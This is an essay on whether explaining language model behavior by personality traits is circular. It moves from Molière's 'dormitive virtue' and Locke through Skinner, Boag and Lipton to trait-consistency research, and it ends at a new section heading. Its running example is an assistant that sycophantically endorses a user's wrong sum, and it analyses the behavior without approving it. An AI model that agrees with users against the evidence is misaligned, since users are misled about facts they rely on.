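# The circularity objection to explaining language model behavior by personality traits

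## The objection and where it comes from

According to the circularity objection, explaining behavior by a personality trait only describes the behavior again in other words. Seventeenth-century philosophers raised this objection against medieval explanations that cited powers and faculties, and twentieth-century psychologists raised it against traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. It is now relevant to language models, the programs behind AI assistants, because researchers and users have begun to explain what these programs write by the personality they seem to have.

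Suppose a user going over household accounts with an assistant writes that 48 and 37 make 75, and the assistant replies that the total is correct, when it should be 85. A natural explanation is that the assistant is agreeable, but the evidence that it is agreeable consists of answers like this one. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum (here, the endorsement of the wrong sum) and the thing offered to explain it the explanans (the agreeableness). An explanation is circular when its explanans only restates its explanandum.

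Research on language models also uses trait words. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of openly downloadable models, lists "sycophantic" as a trait and defines a sycophantic model partly as one that "agrees regardless of evidence". This definition is harmless as a guide to what to look for. But if someone says an assistant agreed with a wrong sum because it is sycophantic, by this definition that means it agreed because it agrees regardless of evidence.

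### The opium scene and its critics

The stock example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's 1673 comedy *Le Malade imaginaire*, which ends with a mock medical examination. A doctor asks the candidate, the hypochondriac of the title, why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it contains a *virtus dormitiva*, a dormitive (sleep-inducing) virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The chorus sings that he has answered very well and deserves to join the profession.

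The rest of the examination makes the joke plainer. The doctors ask how to treat dropsy, asthma, and a patient with fever and a pain in the side, and each time the candidate prescribes an enema, then bleeding, then a purge. If the illness persists, he would bleed and purge the patient again. In a longer text of the scene, on which an English version of Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* is based, he admits that prescribing the usual remedies takes little knowledge and brings in good money. His answer about opium is just as formulaic. A candidate who knows only what a drug does, whether it is opium or rhubarb, can always say that it has a virtue that produces that effect.

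Molière's audience would have recognized what he was mocking. Hutchison's *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies* connects the lines with the late medieval doctrine of qualities, which the Scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval universities, used to explain what things do. Boag's *Explanation in personality psychology* (2011) mentions a similar example, in which Scholastic writers explained the beating of the heart by a "pulsific faculty".

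Joseph Glanvill had already complained about such explanations in 1665, writing that to say fire burns in virtue of its heat is "an empty dry return to the Question". Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, presents this remark alongside others by Nicolas Malebranche and John Locke. Malebranche objected that philosophers multiply entities. They notice that fire heats things, infer that something in fire, distinct from its matter, does the heating, and then repeat the inference for drying, hardening and softening, until fire has "as many faculties or real qualities as effects". Locke objected in 1689 that the words add nothing. He argued that "faculty", "ability" and "power" are names for the same thing, so to credit the body with a digestive faculty is only to say that "digestion is performed by something that is able to digest".

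Locke was willing to keep talk of powers, which he thought too deeply rooted in ordinary language to abolish. Jolley (2021), in *Locke and the Notion of Power*, argues that Locke's quarrel was with people who treat faculties as "so many distinct Agents", as if the will and the understanding were small persons acting on each other. On Jolley's reading, Locke thought an appeal to a power was defensible under two conditions. The speaker must not treat the power as a separate thing, and, at least for physical bodies, the power must rest on properties that the body has in itself, regardless of what it does to other bodies. Later critics of personality traits set very similar conditions.

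### Four complaints and a dilemma

Malebranche and Locke were not making the same complaint, and later critics have run several more together with theirs. Taylor separates four.

The most familiar complaint is that the candidate's answer repeats the question. Nothing explains itself, so an explanation has to differ from what it explains, and "opium has a dormitive virtue" seems to state the same fact as "opium reliably induces sleep". Taylor calls this a lack of explanatory distance. Explaining the assistant's behavior by calling it "agreeable" has the same defect if the word means only "given to agreeing".

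Other critics find the virtue mysterious. Early modern writers used "occult" as an insult for powers that nobody could observe, with no evidence for them except their supposed effects. The twentieth-century philosopher Nelson Goodman was similarly suspicious of dispositions (properties like fragility, which consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions). He listed them with angels and devils among the things he would not accept without explanation. Critics can object in the same way to someone who pictures a model's agreeableness as a hidden presence behind its answers.

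A critic can make a weaker objection, accepting that opium may well have a power to cause sleep but complaining that citing this power leaves out how the drug works. Jennifer McKitrick explains that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble certain peptides the body makes and bind to opiate receptors in the brain. Some philosophers add that the chemistry does all the causing, which makes the power redundant. Whether a model's training and prompts make its traits redundant in the same way is a separate question from whether explaining its behavior by those traits is circular.

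The remaining complaint is that such explanations are too narrow. Some historians read Newton as willing to accept a few basic powers in physics, but none as narrow as a power to cause sleep. Agreeableness is less open to this complaint than the sleep-inducing power that Molière's character attributes to opium. A "tendency to endorse wrong sums" would be just as narrow, but agreeableness also covers flattery, needless apologies and lenient judgments of bad poems.

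The complaints about repetition and mystery are stronger together than apart, because the obvious answer to either one invites the other. If the dormitive virtue is just opium's regular effect on sleepers, it is not mysterious, but it explains nothing, since the regular effect was what needed explaining. If it is instead a distinct feature of opium that produces the effect, the explanation is no longer circular, but its defender must say what the feature is, and the candidate can say only that it makes people sleep. Anyone who calls a model agreeable faces the same choice. If the word summarizes a pattern of agreeing answers, it cannot explain the pattern. If it names whatever produces the pattern, somebody has to say what that is.

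Some philosophers don't think the candidate deserved to be laughed at. Alexander Bird, who holds that the basic properties of matter are purely dispositions, explains why there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium by uranium's disposition to chain-react and explode before it reaches that weight. Taylor points out that this explanation has the same form as the answer about opium. Taylor proposes that an explanation must report something that what it explains really depends on, and must also suit the occasion. Whether opium's effects depend on a dormitive virtue is then a question for metaphysics. Even if they do, people in a clinical setting usually want a mechanism, and the candidate did not offer one.

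Taylor also notes that the candidate's answer is useful in one respect, because it locates the cause in the opium rather than in the sleepers or their surroundings. For example, "Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue" is informative because Laura might instead have fallen asleep because she'd had a long day. "Because it is agreeable" is similarly useful, if true, since it suggests that the assistant's trouble lies in how the model treats what users tell it and not in its arithmetic. But it doesn't explain what about the model makes it treat users' claims this way.

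### From faculties to personality traits

In psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency that observers ascribe to a person from how that person behaves. *Character and Consistency*, a chapter on the moral psychology of character, says that if a person has a trait, then in conditions that call for it they will show the matching behavior with a probability markedly above chance. Traits in this sense are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass that would break if struck. The chapter concedes that talk of dispositions "risks vacuity" when it amounts to saying that someone acted in a certain way because they were disposed to act that way.

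Most research on human personality uses five broad dimensions, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists arrived at them by collecting the adjectives people use to describe one another, having people rated on those adjectives, and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find which ratings rise and fall together. Agreeableness runs from cold and quarrelsome to warm, trusting and cooperative. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire, often a self-report, in which people answer questions about themselves.

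The behaviorist B. F. Skinner attacked trait explanations in 1953, before the Big Five existed in their present form. He argued that "he eats" and "he is hungry" describe a single set of facts, as do "he plays well" and "he has musical ability". The mistake starts with a change in grammar. People speak first of intelligent behavior, then of behavior that shows intelligence, and finally of behavior that is the effect of intelligence, without observing anything new along the way. Skinner called this habit "dangerous because it suggests that we have found the cause" (quoted in Boag), so nobody keeps looking for it.

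Skinner also held that independent information about the inner state would break the circle. Thirst, for example, can be seen as the middle link in a chain that begins with hours without water and ends with drinking. If an observer infers the thirst only from the drinking, citing the thirst does not explain the drinking. But with independent information about the thirst, the observer could predict the drinking without knowing anything about the animal's past. Skinner believed that such information was rarely available, and that psychologists would do better to study the outside conditions directly.

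A year later the psychologist John Maze called this error "verbal magic": naming a kind of event and then using the name to explain why such events happen. In 1999 Albert Bandura made the same objection to the Big Five. Psychologists measure conscientiousness by asking people whether they work hard and get their jobs done, then report that conscientiousness affects how well people perform at work. Bandura objected to treating diligence as a cause of itself, because then "behavior becomes the cause of behavior", though he did not object to using past diligence to predict future diligence.

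Boag turns these remarks into a general requirement. A cause must be distinct from its effect, so anyone who proposes a cause must be able to describe the cause's own properties without mentioning the effect. Saying that one factory makes more goods than another because it is more productive does not explain the difference. A physicist can cite the molecular structure of glass to explain why it breaks, but not its fragility, because only the structure can be described without mentioning breakage. Boag also names a related error, reification, which is treating something a person does, or a relation the person stands in, as a further thing inside the person. Locke made much the same complaint about treating faculties as agents.

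Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, the best-known defenders of the Big Five as causes, accept that a summary of behavior cannot explain the behavior. They answer that traits are underlying tendencies, which produce the patterns that observers summarize. But they also write that traits "can only be inferred from behavior and experience", and that no brain scan or dissection would ever find openness among the neurons. Boag replies that such traits have no better standing than the soul. The dilemma is the same as in the opium example, since McCrae and Costa avoid merely repeating the description by positing something they cannot describe. They don't tie traits to a particular biology because many different mechanisms might support the same tendency. Even Martians, with nervous systems quite unlike ours, might in principle have personality traits. If Martians could, it is hard to see why a language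 model could not, and Boag's challenge would then apply to the model too.

### The argument for people and for models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on huge amounts of text. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network passes the text so far through many layers of calculation and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with every new text, while the weights stay fixed after training. The text the model starts from is called the prompt. For an assistant, the prompt generally contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's message.

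Developers make an assistant by taking a trained model, called the base model, and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) cites research suggesting that fine-tuned models may give more agreeable and emotionally stable responses than base models in some contexts. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changes how models write, but it leaves open whether fine-tuning gives them a trait that causes them to write that way.

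In the household accounts example, described in these terms, the user's message produced activations that gave a high probability to words like "yes" and "correct". This description doesn't mention agreeableness, so a defender of the trait has to explain how agreeableness relates to the events described. A critic will say that the word only renames them, just as "dormitive virtue" only renames opium's tendency to cause sleep.

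For human traits, the critic's argument runs as follows.

1. A trait such as agreeableness covers no more than the behavior that psychologists invoke it to explain. *(Those who reply with cross-situational generality deny this: the trait covers many different situations.)*
2. Nobody can pick out or describe the trait apart from that behavior. *(Those who reply with independent identification deny this.)*
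3. The trait yields no correct predictions beyond the behavior from which psychologists inferred it. *(Those who reply with predictive surplus deny this.)*
4. An explanans of which all this is true only restates its explanandum.
5. An explanans that only restates its explanandum does not explain it.
6. Therefore the trait does not explain the behavior.

The version for language models changes the opening premises and keeps the rest.

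1. "Agreeable", said of a model, covers no more than the agreeing answers that someone wants to explain, such as the endorsement of the wrong sum. *(Cross-situational generality.)*
2. Nobody can pick out or describe the model's agreeableness apart from those answers, in its activations or anywhere else. *(Independent identification.)*
3. Calling the model agreeable yields no correct predictions beyond the answers that led someone to call it so. *(Predictive surplus.)*
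4. An explanans of which all this is true only restates its explanandum.
5. An explanans that only restates its explanandum does not explain it.
6. Therefore the model's agreeableness does not explain its answers.

Observers do infer traits from behavior, but neither version of the objection uses this as a premise. It is legitimate to infer a cause from its effects and then explain the effects by the cause. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Neptune explained the irregularities. But Neptune also had a mass and a position, and astronomers could observe it through a telescope. The critic denies that agreeableness has anything corresponding to the mass and the position.

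People and models differ most on the premise about identifying the trait. Skinner wrote in 1953 that direct information about inner states was almost never available, and much of that remains true for the human brain. With an openly downloadable model, researchers can record every activation and alter any of them, so lack of access is no longer a reason not to look for the trait inside the model. This access does not show that there is a trait to find, because billions of recorded numbers do not by themselves describe agreeableness.

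Premise 4 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. As it stands, the critic needs all of the first three premises, so a defender who refutes any one of them blocks the argument, but hasn't yet shown that the trait explains anything. Boag would want a stricter premise, though it looks too strong. Under it, nothing can explain a piece of behavior unless someone can describe it apart from that behavior, however many situations it covers and however well it predicts. A defender could then answer the objection only by identifying the trait independently. But Gregor Mendel explained the ratios of tall and short pea plants by hereditary factors that he could describe only through their effects on the plants, decades before biologists traced them to chromosomes, and it would be odd to call his explanation verbal magic.

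## Stating what is explained and what is meant to explain it

Whether "it agreed because it is agreeable" is circular depends on what the speaker means by "agreed" and "agreeable". "Agreed" may refer to one answer or to a habit, and "agreeable" can mean a record of past behavior, what the model would do in certain conditions, or a cause inside it. So the first step in judging a trait explanation is to state exactly what behavior it explains and what the trait word means.

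### One answer, a regularity or a contrast

In the household accounts example, the thing to be explained is a single answer, in which the assistant told the user that 48 and 37 make 75. Someone might instead want to explain a pattern, such as the assistant's tendency to endorse wrong sums that users propose, or a difference between two models, one of which endorsed the sum while the other corrected it when given the same message.

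Taylor has a sentence about opium for each case:

- A regularity: opium reliably induces sleep because it has a dormitive virtue.
- A single event: Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue.
- A contrast: Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah had not.

Critics mostly attack the sentence about the regularity, which is the hardest to defend because its two halves may state the same fact. Laura's falling asleep is a different fact from opium's power, since it is one event on one evening and opium would have had its power even if she had never taken it. A skeptic can still object that taking the opium is enough to explain her sleep. "Laura fell asleep because she took opium" is already a good explanation, and mentioning the virtue adds only that her sleep was no coincidence.

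The contrastive sentence is easier to defend. Lipton (2000) points out in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that many requests for explanation have the form "Why P rather than Q?", and that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between the two. Warmer air explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Untreated syphilis can explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a partial paralysis, if Jones never had syphilis, but it can't explain why Smith rather than Doe did if Doe also had untreated syphilis.

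By the same standard, the explanation "this assistant endorsed the sum and the other corrected it because this one is more agreeable" fails if the two are equally agreeable, which a critic can check. It also rules out the message as the source of the difference, since both assistants received the same one. But the speaker needs grounds other than these two responses for calling one assistant more agreeable. If "more agreeable" means only that it endorsed this sum and the other didn't, the explanation restates the difference it was meant to explain.

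### What "agreeable" can mean

In its weakest sense, a trait description summarizes past behavior. "The assistant is agreeable" then means that it has mostly agreed with users so far. This summary can't explain the behavior it summarizes, but the user can learn from it that the answer about the accounts wasn't unusual.

A trait word can also name a disposition. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) treats a disposition as a plain if-then statement. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle applied this idea to character in 1949. According to Fileva's *Two Senses of “Why”*, Ryle took "he is vain" to mean roughly that he would do whatever he thought would win him admiration and envy. A disposition is more than a record of past behavior, because a glass can be fragile even if nobody has ever struck it, and a model can be agreeable before its first conversation.

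Behavior doesn't always match disposition, which is a problem for the simple analysis. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it. David Lewis imagined the reverse case, a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would end up in pieces if struck, because someone within earshot hates styrofoam and tears up any dish that makes the telltale sound. Developers' instructions can have both effects on a model. An agreeable model may correct the user if it is told to recalculate every total before replying, and a model with no such tendency may endorse 75 if it is told never to contradict a customer. Anyone who calls "the assistant" agreeable should therefore say whether they mean the model alone or the model together with its instructions.

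The usual fix is to add "under standard conditions" to the definition, but this can make it empty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some philosophers worry that "it would break if struck, other things being equal" means only "it would break unless it didn't". Someone who says a model is agreeable but dismisses every correction as a special case makes that claim empty in the same way. To avoid this, the exceptions must be listed before anyone looks at the model's answers.

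David Manley and Ryan Wasserman avoid such lists by counting cases. On their analysis, an object is disposed to behave a certain way under certain conditions if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible situations where those conditions hold. One object is more disposed than another if its proportion is higher. This suits language models, which often give different answers to the same message. If one model would endorse the wrong sum in 60 of 100 varied conversations and another in 15, the first is more disposed to endorse it. The difficulty is deciding which conversations to count and how much weight to give each.

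In the most ambitious sense, a trait is an underlying cause of behavior. *Trait explanations in personality psychology* (McCrae and Costa, 1995) treats human traits this way. Lewis's own analysis of dispositions comes close. He held that a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that would, together with a blow, cause it to break. Anyone who calls the glass fragile therefore has to accept that it has such a property, but doesn't have to know what the property is.

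If "agreeable" works like this, calling a model agreeable implies that something in the model combines with the user's message to produce agreement. This claim has little content, but it could be false, for example if the developer's instructions alone produced the agreement. It can still be useful while the property remains unidentified. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, observes that an explanation can succeed even if nobody can explain the explanans. For example, the same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon takes as long to spin once as to complete an orbit. Someone can understand this explanation without knowing why the two periods match.

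### Traits as scores

Early research on the traits of language models dealt with the problem of hidden causes by leaving them out. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes what it calls a behaviorist view, defining traits by a model's inputs and outputs alone, in order to use words such as "truthful" and "sycophantic" without treating models as people.

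Their definition starts with a measure, a function *m* that takes a list of contexts and responses and returns a score:

*m*(⟨(*c*₀, *r*₀), …, (*c*ₙ, *r*ₙ)⟩) = *s*

Here each *c* is a text given to the model, each *r* is the model's response, and a trait is a particular score *s*. For truthfulness, *s* could be the percentage of questions the model answers truthfully. For the tendency in the accounts example, it could be the percentage of wrong sums the model endorses. The closer a model's scores stay to *s* when researchers draw new samples, the more consistently it shows the trait. Ward and colleagues measure this by the average squared distance from *s*.

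In their first experiment, they asked three OpenAI models yes-or-no questions designed to reveal hostility to LGBTQ people. They drew 100 questions at a time, recorded the percentage of hostile answers, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4's scores were less hostile and more consistent than those of the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-3. These models are now several generations old, so the definition is more interesting today than the ranking.

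A score of this kind can't explain the answers it was calculated from, just as a batting average can't explain the hits it counts. It can't explain the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-3 either, since the difference in their scores is that contrast stated in numbers. A steady score also doesn't show that a model tends in one direction. A program that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would score close to 50 percent on every long test, and by this definition that score would be a consistent trait, even though the program favors neither answer.

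The definition is better at showing what the answers depend on. Ward and colleagues call a trait stationary if the model's scores stay the same whatever happened earlier in the conversation, and reflective if they mirror the earlier behavior. To tell these apart, they began conversations with ready-made answers, some harmful and some harmless, and then asked the model new multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's harmfulness hardly changed with the earlier answers, while an older model, davinci, tended to continue in the same manner. GPT-4 did become less truthful, however, after a long run of untruthful answers.

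These results help explain the models' behavior even though they don't show what happens inside the models. If GPT-4 refuses a harmful request as often after a conversation full of harmful answers as after one full of harmless answers, the earlier conversation did not cause the refusal. If its untruthful answers follow a long run of untruthful ones, the conversation is a large part of the explanation, and "because it is untruthful" would be misleading. A behavioral score can therefore help locate a cause without describing it. Ward and colleagues caution that multiple-choice questions give a narrow view of a model and that their results may not carry over to other settings.

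### Circular meaning and circular evidence

People use "circularity" for two different objections, one about meaning and one about evidence. The first is the familiar objection that the explanation only repeats the behavior. The second is that, even if the trait is something more than the behavior, the behavior is the only reason to believe the trait exists.

The complaint about evidence also has a history in psychology. Boag quotes John Maze, who wrote in 1993 that instincts and drives defined by what they make people do "can be postulated without check", because the behavior that prompted the idea is always there to support it. A psychologist who sees people collecting stamps can propose a stamp-collecting drive, and every stamp collector will seem to confirm it.

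But an explanation can be good even when the thing it explains is also the evidence for it, as the inference to Neptune showed. The philosopher Carl Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing. For example, someone who finds footprints in fresh snow concludes that a person walked past. The passer-by explains the footprints, and the footprints may be the only evidence that there was a passer-by.

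Lipton argues that this loop is harmless because the hypothesis explains the observation and the observation supports the hypothesis, which are different relations. The loop would be vicious if someone inferred the passer-by from the footprints and then cited the passer-by as proof that there were footprints. Someone who asks why there are footprints already accepts that they exist, so they don't need that proof.

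Like Neptune, a passer-by has properties, such as a weight and a stride, that one can describe without mentioning the evidence. Dispositions can meet this standard too. A doctor may infer a patient's penicillin allergy from the same rash that the allergy explains. The explanation is sound because an allergy is an immune reaction, which a skin test may later confirm. If "allergic to penicillin" meant only "gets a rash after taking penicillin", the explanation would be circular in meaning, and observing more rashes wouldn't change that.

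Maze's complaint still has some force, because a drive invented to explain a behavior can't be tested. No discovery about stamp collectors could count against a stamp-collecting drive, whereas tracks that stopped in the middle of an open field would count against the hypothesis that someone had passed by. A self-evidencing explanation also has to be better than the alternatives. Lipton defends an account of inference on which scientists accept the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence, provided that the explanation is good enough.

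By this standard, the assistant's agreement with one wrong sum is weak evidence that it is agreeable. It may instead have added badly, or its developer may have told it to keep its replies positive. More evidence can help separate these explanations. If the assistant answers 85 when someone simply asks for the total of 48 and 37, bad arithmetic becomes less likely. But more evidence can't fix an explanation in which the trait and the behavior it is meant to explain are the same thing.

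### Dependence and occasion

An explanation that isn't circular may still fail one of Taylor's two requirements, that it report a real dependence and that it suit the occasion. If a car crashed because its brakes failed, the crash depended on the failure as an effect depends on its cause. Taylor also allows dependence that isn't causal. A wall is red because it is scarlet, for instance, although being scarlet doesn't cause it to be red. Someone could therefore say that a model's regular agreement depends on its agreeableness without claiming that one causes the other. But if the agreeableness simply is the pattern of agreeing answers, there is no dependence to report.

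The right occasion for an explanation depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they want to do with the answer. Taylor illustrates a mismatch with a joke from the television comedy *Police Squad*. A detective asks where a rock thrown through a window came from, and a forensic scientist explains how the earth cooled and formed a crust. The reply is true and explains a good deal, but it is useless to the detective. A user deciding whether to recheck the other totals may only need to know that the assistant tends to go along with whatever users propose, but an engineer who has to correct this needs to know how the tendency works.

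Lipton makes a related distinction between likely explanations, which are probably true, and lovely ones, which would give a lot of understanding if they were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power is very likely but not at all lovely. A scientist can accept both this explanation and a chemical one. Similarly, someone who discovers how a model comes to agree so often can still be right to call it agreeable.

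Traits answer some "why" questions better than others. Fileva imagines asking a colleague why a co-worker, Jill, always frowns at you. Jill's coldness to Paul, Sarah, bank accountants and baristas doesn't cause her to frown at you, so it would be absurd to cite it as the reason. But hearing about it may still tell you whether she has something against you in particular, which is what you wanted to know. Fileva accepts that this is a dormitive-virtue explanation and thinks it is usually enough for a co-worker, though a psychologist would want to know what made Jill unfriendly.

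On Fileva's account, we do more than report consistent behavior when we explain an action by a trait. Someone who asks "Why did he do it?" may want to know the person's reasons, or why he acted on those reasons when he had others. If a man gives his supervisor a card "because he is kind", the trait indicates what sort of reason he had, such as wanting to cheer her up, whereas if he did it because he is obsequious, he probably wanted something from her. When Abe returns a stranger's lost wallet with $200 in it, he also has a reason to keep the money, and "because he is honest" explains why he didn't act on that reason. If Abe picks up his own lost wallet, nobody looks for a trait to explain it, because he had no sensible alternative.

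On this account, a trait explanation also requires another course that the person could sensibly have taken, whether or not anybody takes it. This corrects a common view in psychology, that traits explain why people differ. Fileva borrows the philosopher John Doris's objection that everyone in a community could be honest, and the word would still apply to each of them. So an explanation of a model's behavior can contrast two possible answers as well as two models. It would be fair to ask why a model endorsed the sum rather than correcting it, even if every assistant endorsed it.

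The account may be hard to extend to models, however, because Fileva holds that traits generally explain only what people do for reasons. Curiosity doesn't explain why a sleepwalker rummages through his wife's files, and cleanliness doesn't explain compulsive hand-washing. *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* (2015), a conference paper in personality psychology, similarly treats trait explanations as showing why a rational being would act in a certain way. If language models don't act for reasons, then on these accounts "agreeable" describes their answers without explaining them.

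Ward and colleagues think it is unclear how far language models can be said to have beliefs and intentions, but they propose a behavioral test for intention. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model tells the user to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way and the model changes its advice, the researchers conclude that the model intended to get an ambulance to the user. One could adapt this test to the household accounts. If the assistant endorses wrong sums in order to please, it should stop when a user says that finding mistakes would please them most. A model that passed would be responding to considerations much as a person with a motive does, though a skeptic could still deny that it has reasons.

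### The household accounts in four sentences

The claim about the assistant can now be written in four ways:

1. The assistant endorsed this wrong sum because it is agreeable.
2. The assistant regularly endorses users' wrong sums because it is agreeable.
3. This assistant endorsed the sum, and another corrected it, because this one is more agreeable.
4. The assistant endorsed the sum because something in its weights, which also leads it to flatter users, made agreement more probable than correction.

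The sentence about a single answer is acceptable if "agreeable" names a disposition, because it then means that the answer wasn't a fluke and the user should expect more like it. That is about as much as people learn about Jill, and it may be all the user needs. If the word only sums up earlier answers, the sentence groups this answer with them without explaining it.

The sentence that explains the regularity is closest to Molière's example of a circular explanation. If being agreeable means being disposed to endorse what users say, then regularly endorsing their wrong sums is part of being agreeable. The sentence avoids circularity only if the speaker uses "agreeable" to mean something that produces the regularity, or can at least show that the word covers much more than endorsing sums.

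The comparison between assistants is a stronger explanation, as long as the evidence for "more agreeable" comes from other conversations. It attributes the behavior to a difference between the two models, so it would be wrong if they were equally agreeable or if only one of them had instructions to avoid contradicting customers. It doesn't identify what that difference is, so it would be more likely to satisfy someone choosing between the assistants than someone trying to repair one.

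The sentence about the weights isn't circular in meaning, because weights are numbers that one can describe without mentioning agreement. It could also be false in more ways than the other sentences. It is false if the developer's instructions produced the endorsement and no such tendency in the model contributed, or if the flattery and the endorsement have separate sources. But the word "something" doesn't specify what in the weights is responsible, and one wrong answer about a household budget is far too little evidence to identify it.

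## Testing whether the trait holds across situations

Defenders who argue that traits hold across situations reject the objection's first premise, that "agreeable" covers only the answers someone wants to explain. An agreeable assistant endorses wrong sums, but it also praises weak poems, apologizes for mistakes it didn't make, and abandons a correct answer when the user sounds doubtful. These behaviors don't look much alike, so someone who knows only about the sums learns something new about how the assistant treats poems when told that it is agreeable.

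Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, argues that the charge of circularity fits narrow traits better than broad ones. An observer who notices that someone has many friends may infer that the person is extraverted, and then expect them to be energetic and to like loud music. Funder holds that this inference is not circular because the expectation might be wrong. But an observer who sees someone dominate business meetings, and infers a tendency to dominate business meetings, has added almost nothing to the observation.

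Defining traits narrowly also leads to more and more of them. Funder imagines Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home. At home, she defers to her husband about dinner but not about money, so describing her soon requires a separate trait for household spending. Bandura similarly joked about dividing the self into a tennis self and a golfing self, and then the golfing self into a driving self and a putting self. Dividing traits further is tempting because a trait predicts a behavior better the more closely its definition matches that behavior. A "tendency to endorse wrong sums in household accounts" would probably predict the assistant's next endorsement better than agreeableness would, but it would explain less.

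### A wider summary is still a summary

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the explanation is circular. If "agreeable" means "endorses wrong sums, praises weak poems, apologizes needlessly and so on", then calling a model agreeable doesn't explain why it endorsed a wrong sum, because endorsing wrong sums is part of what the word means. Similarly, saying that a shop is shut all week doesn't explain why it is shut on Tuesday.

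Descriptions that cover many behaviors are also easy to invent. Someone could coin a word for assistants that endorse wrong sums, overuse semicolons and write good limericks, but nobody would think the word explained any of these behaviors. "Agreeable" is better than this invented word only if agreeable behaviors go together, so that a model that tends to show one of them is more likely than other models to show the rest. This is an empirical claim that could be false, and it doesn't follow from a description of any single behavior.

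To refute the first premise, a defender has to show that the behaviors occur together, though a critic who accepts the evidence can still ask why they do. For the household accounts, a tester would choose behaviors that don't share the same wording, and would do so before looking at any results. The tester would then measure each behavior in many conversations with many models, and check whether the models that endorse wrong sums most often also praise weak poems most often. Psychologists have run such tests on people for about a century, and the early results dismayed them.

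### Mischel's coefficient and Epstein's averages

Psychologists usually express consistency as a correlation, a number that is 0 when two measurements are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes how Theodore Newcomb studied 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp in the 1920s. Newcomb collected daily records of behavior related to extraversion, such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals. If extraversion were a general trait, the boys who were most outgoing in one situation should also have been the most outgoing in others. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14.

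In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Mischel argued that such results were typical. In a passage that Funder quotes, he proposed the name "personality coefficient" for the correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between questionnaire trait scores and behavior measured in some other way. A correlation of 0.30 means that the score accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the behavior (0.30 squared). Later critics raised the upper figure to 0.40.

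Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been looking at too few occasions. A single act depends on mood, company and luck as well as on character, but over many acts these influences tend to cancel out. A standard result in statistics, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of the effect. If single measurements correlate with each other at *r*, then two averages, each of *k* such measurements, should correlate at

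*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With Newcomb's figure of 0.14 and averages over 21 situations, this comes to 2.94 / 3.80, or about 0.77. The boys can therefore look very inconsistent from one situation to the next even though their averages are quite consistent.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested this in everyday life. They gave 42 students alarm watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks, and at each alarm the students recorded how they felt and what they were doing. They used the resulting 3,512 reports to compare work with recreation, company with solitude, and novel situations with typical ones. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but averages were mostly stable over time and consistent across situations. For pleasant and unpleasant moods, the stability over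 three weeks was about 0.8. However, the students were reporting their own feelings, so the study is better evidence about moods than about behavior.

Diener and Larsen also suggest why earlier studies disagreed. A 1936 study of punctuality, which measured single acts, found little consistency across settings. A 1978 study of delinquents found correlations of 0.42 for apathetic behavior and 0.52 for angry or defiant behavior, but its data came from raters, who probably averaged many occasions in their heads.

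Mischel accepts that averages reveal stable differences between people, but he objects that averaging discards information about the situation. He imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies people he has power over and is friendly to those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. If these patterns persist, they are clues to what each person wants, and the average conceals them. Mischel and his colleagues looked for such patterns at another summer camp, where they recorded how children behaved in situations such as when peers teased them or adults warned them. A child's aggression in one kind of situation poorly predicted the same child's aggression in another. Funder replies that these individual patterns are less stable than average levels, citing a 2008 study that found stabilities of around 0.80 for the averages and 0.30 for the patterns.

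Funder considers the wider debate over, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) agrees that few psychologists would now defend the more extreme claims against traits. Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had wrongly taken his book to mean that people show no consistency. Critics had also treated a correlation of 0.40 as very small. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, a correlation of that size lets someone predict which of two things a person will do with about 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The same chapter puts the typical effect of a situation in a social psychology experiment at only 0.21. Psychologists still disagree about whether a person's variation between situations is mostly noise or part of the personality.

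Epstein's reply limits what a trait can explain. Averaging supports claims about what someone does in general and about how people differ, but it ignores what is specific to each occasion. An assistant's average agreeableness could be perfectly stable and still explain very little about why it endorsed a particular sum in a particular conversation.

### Zhao and colleagues' test of 80 models

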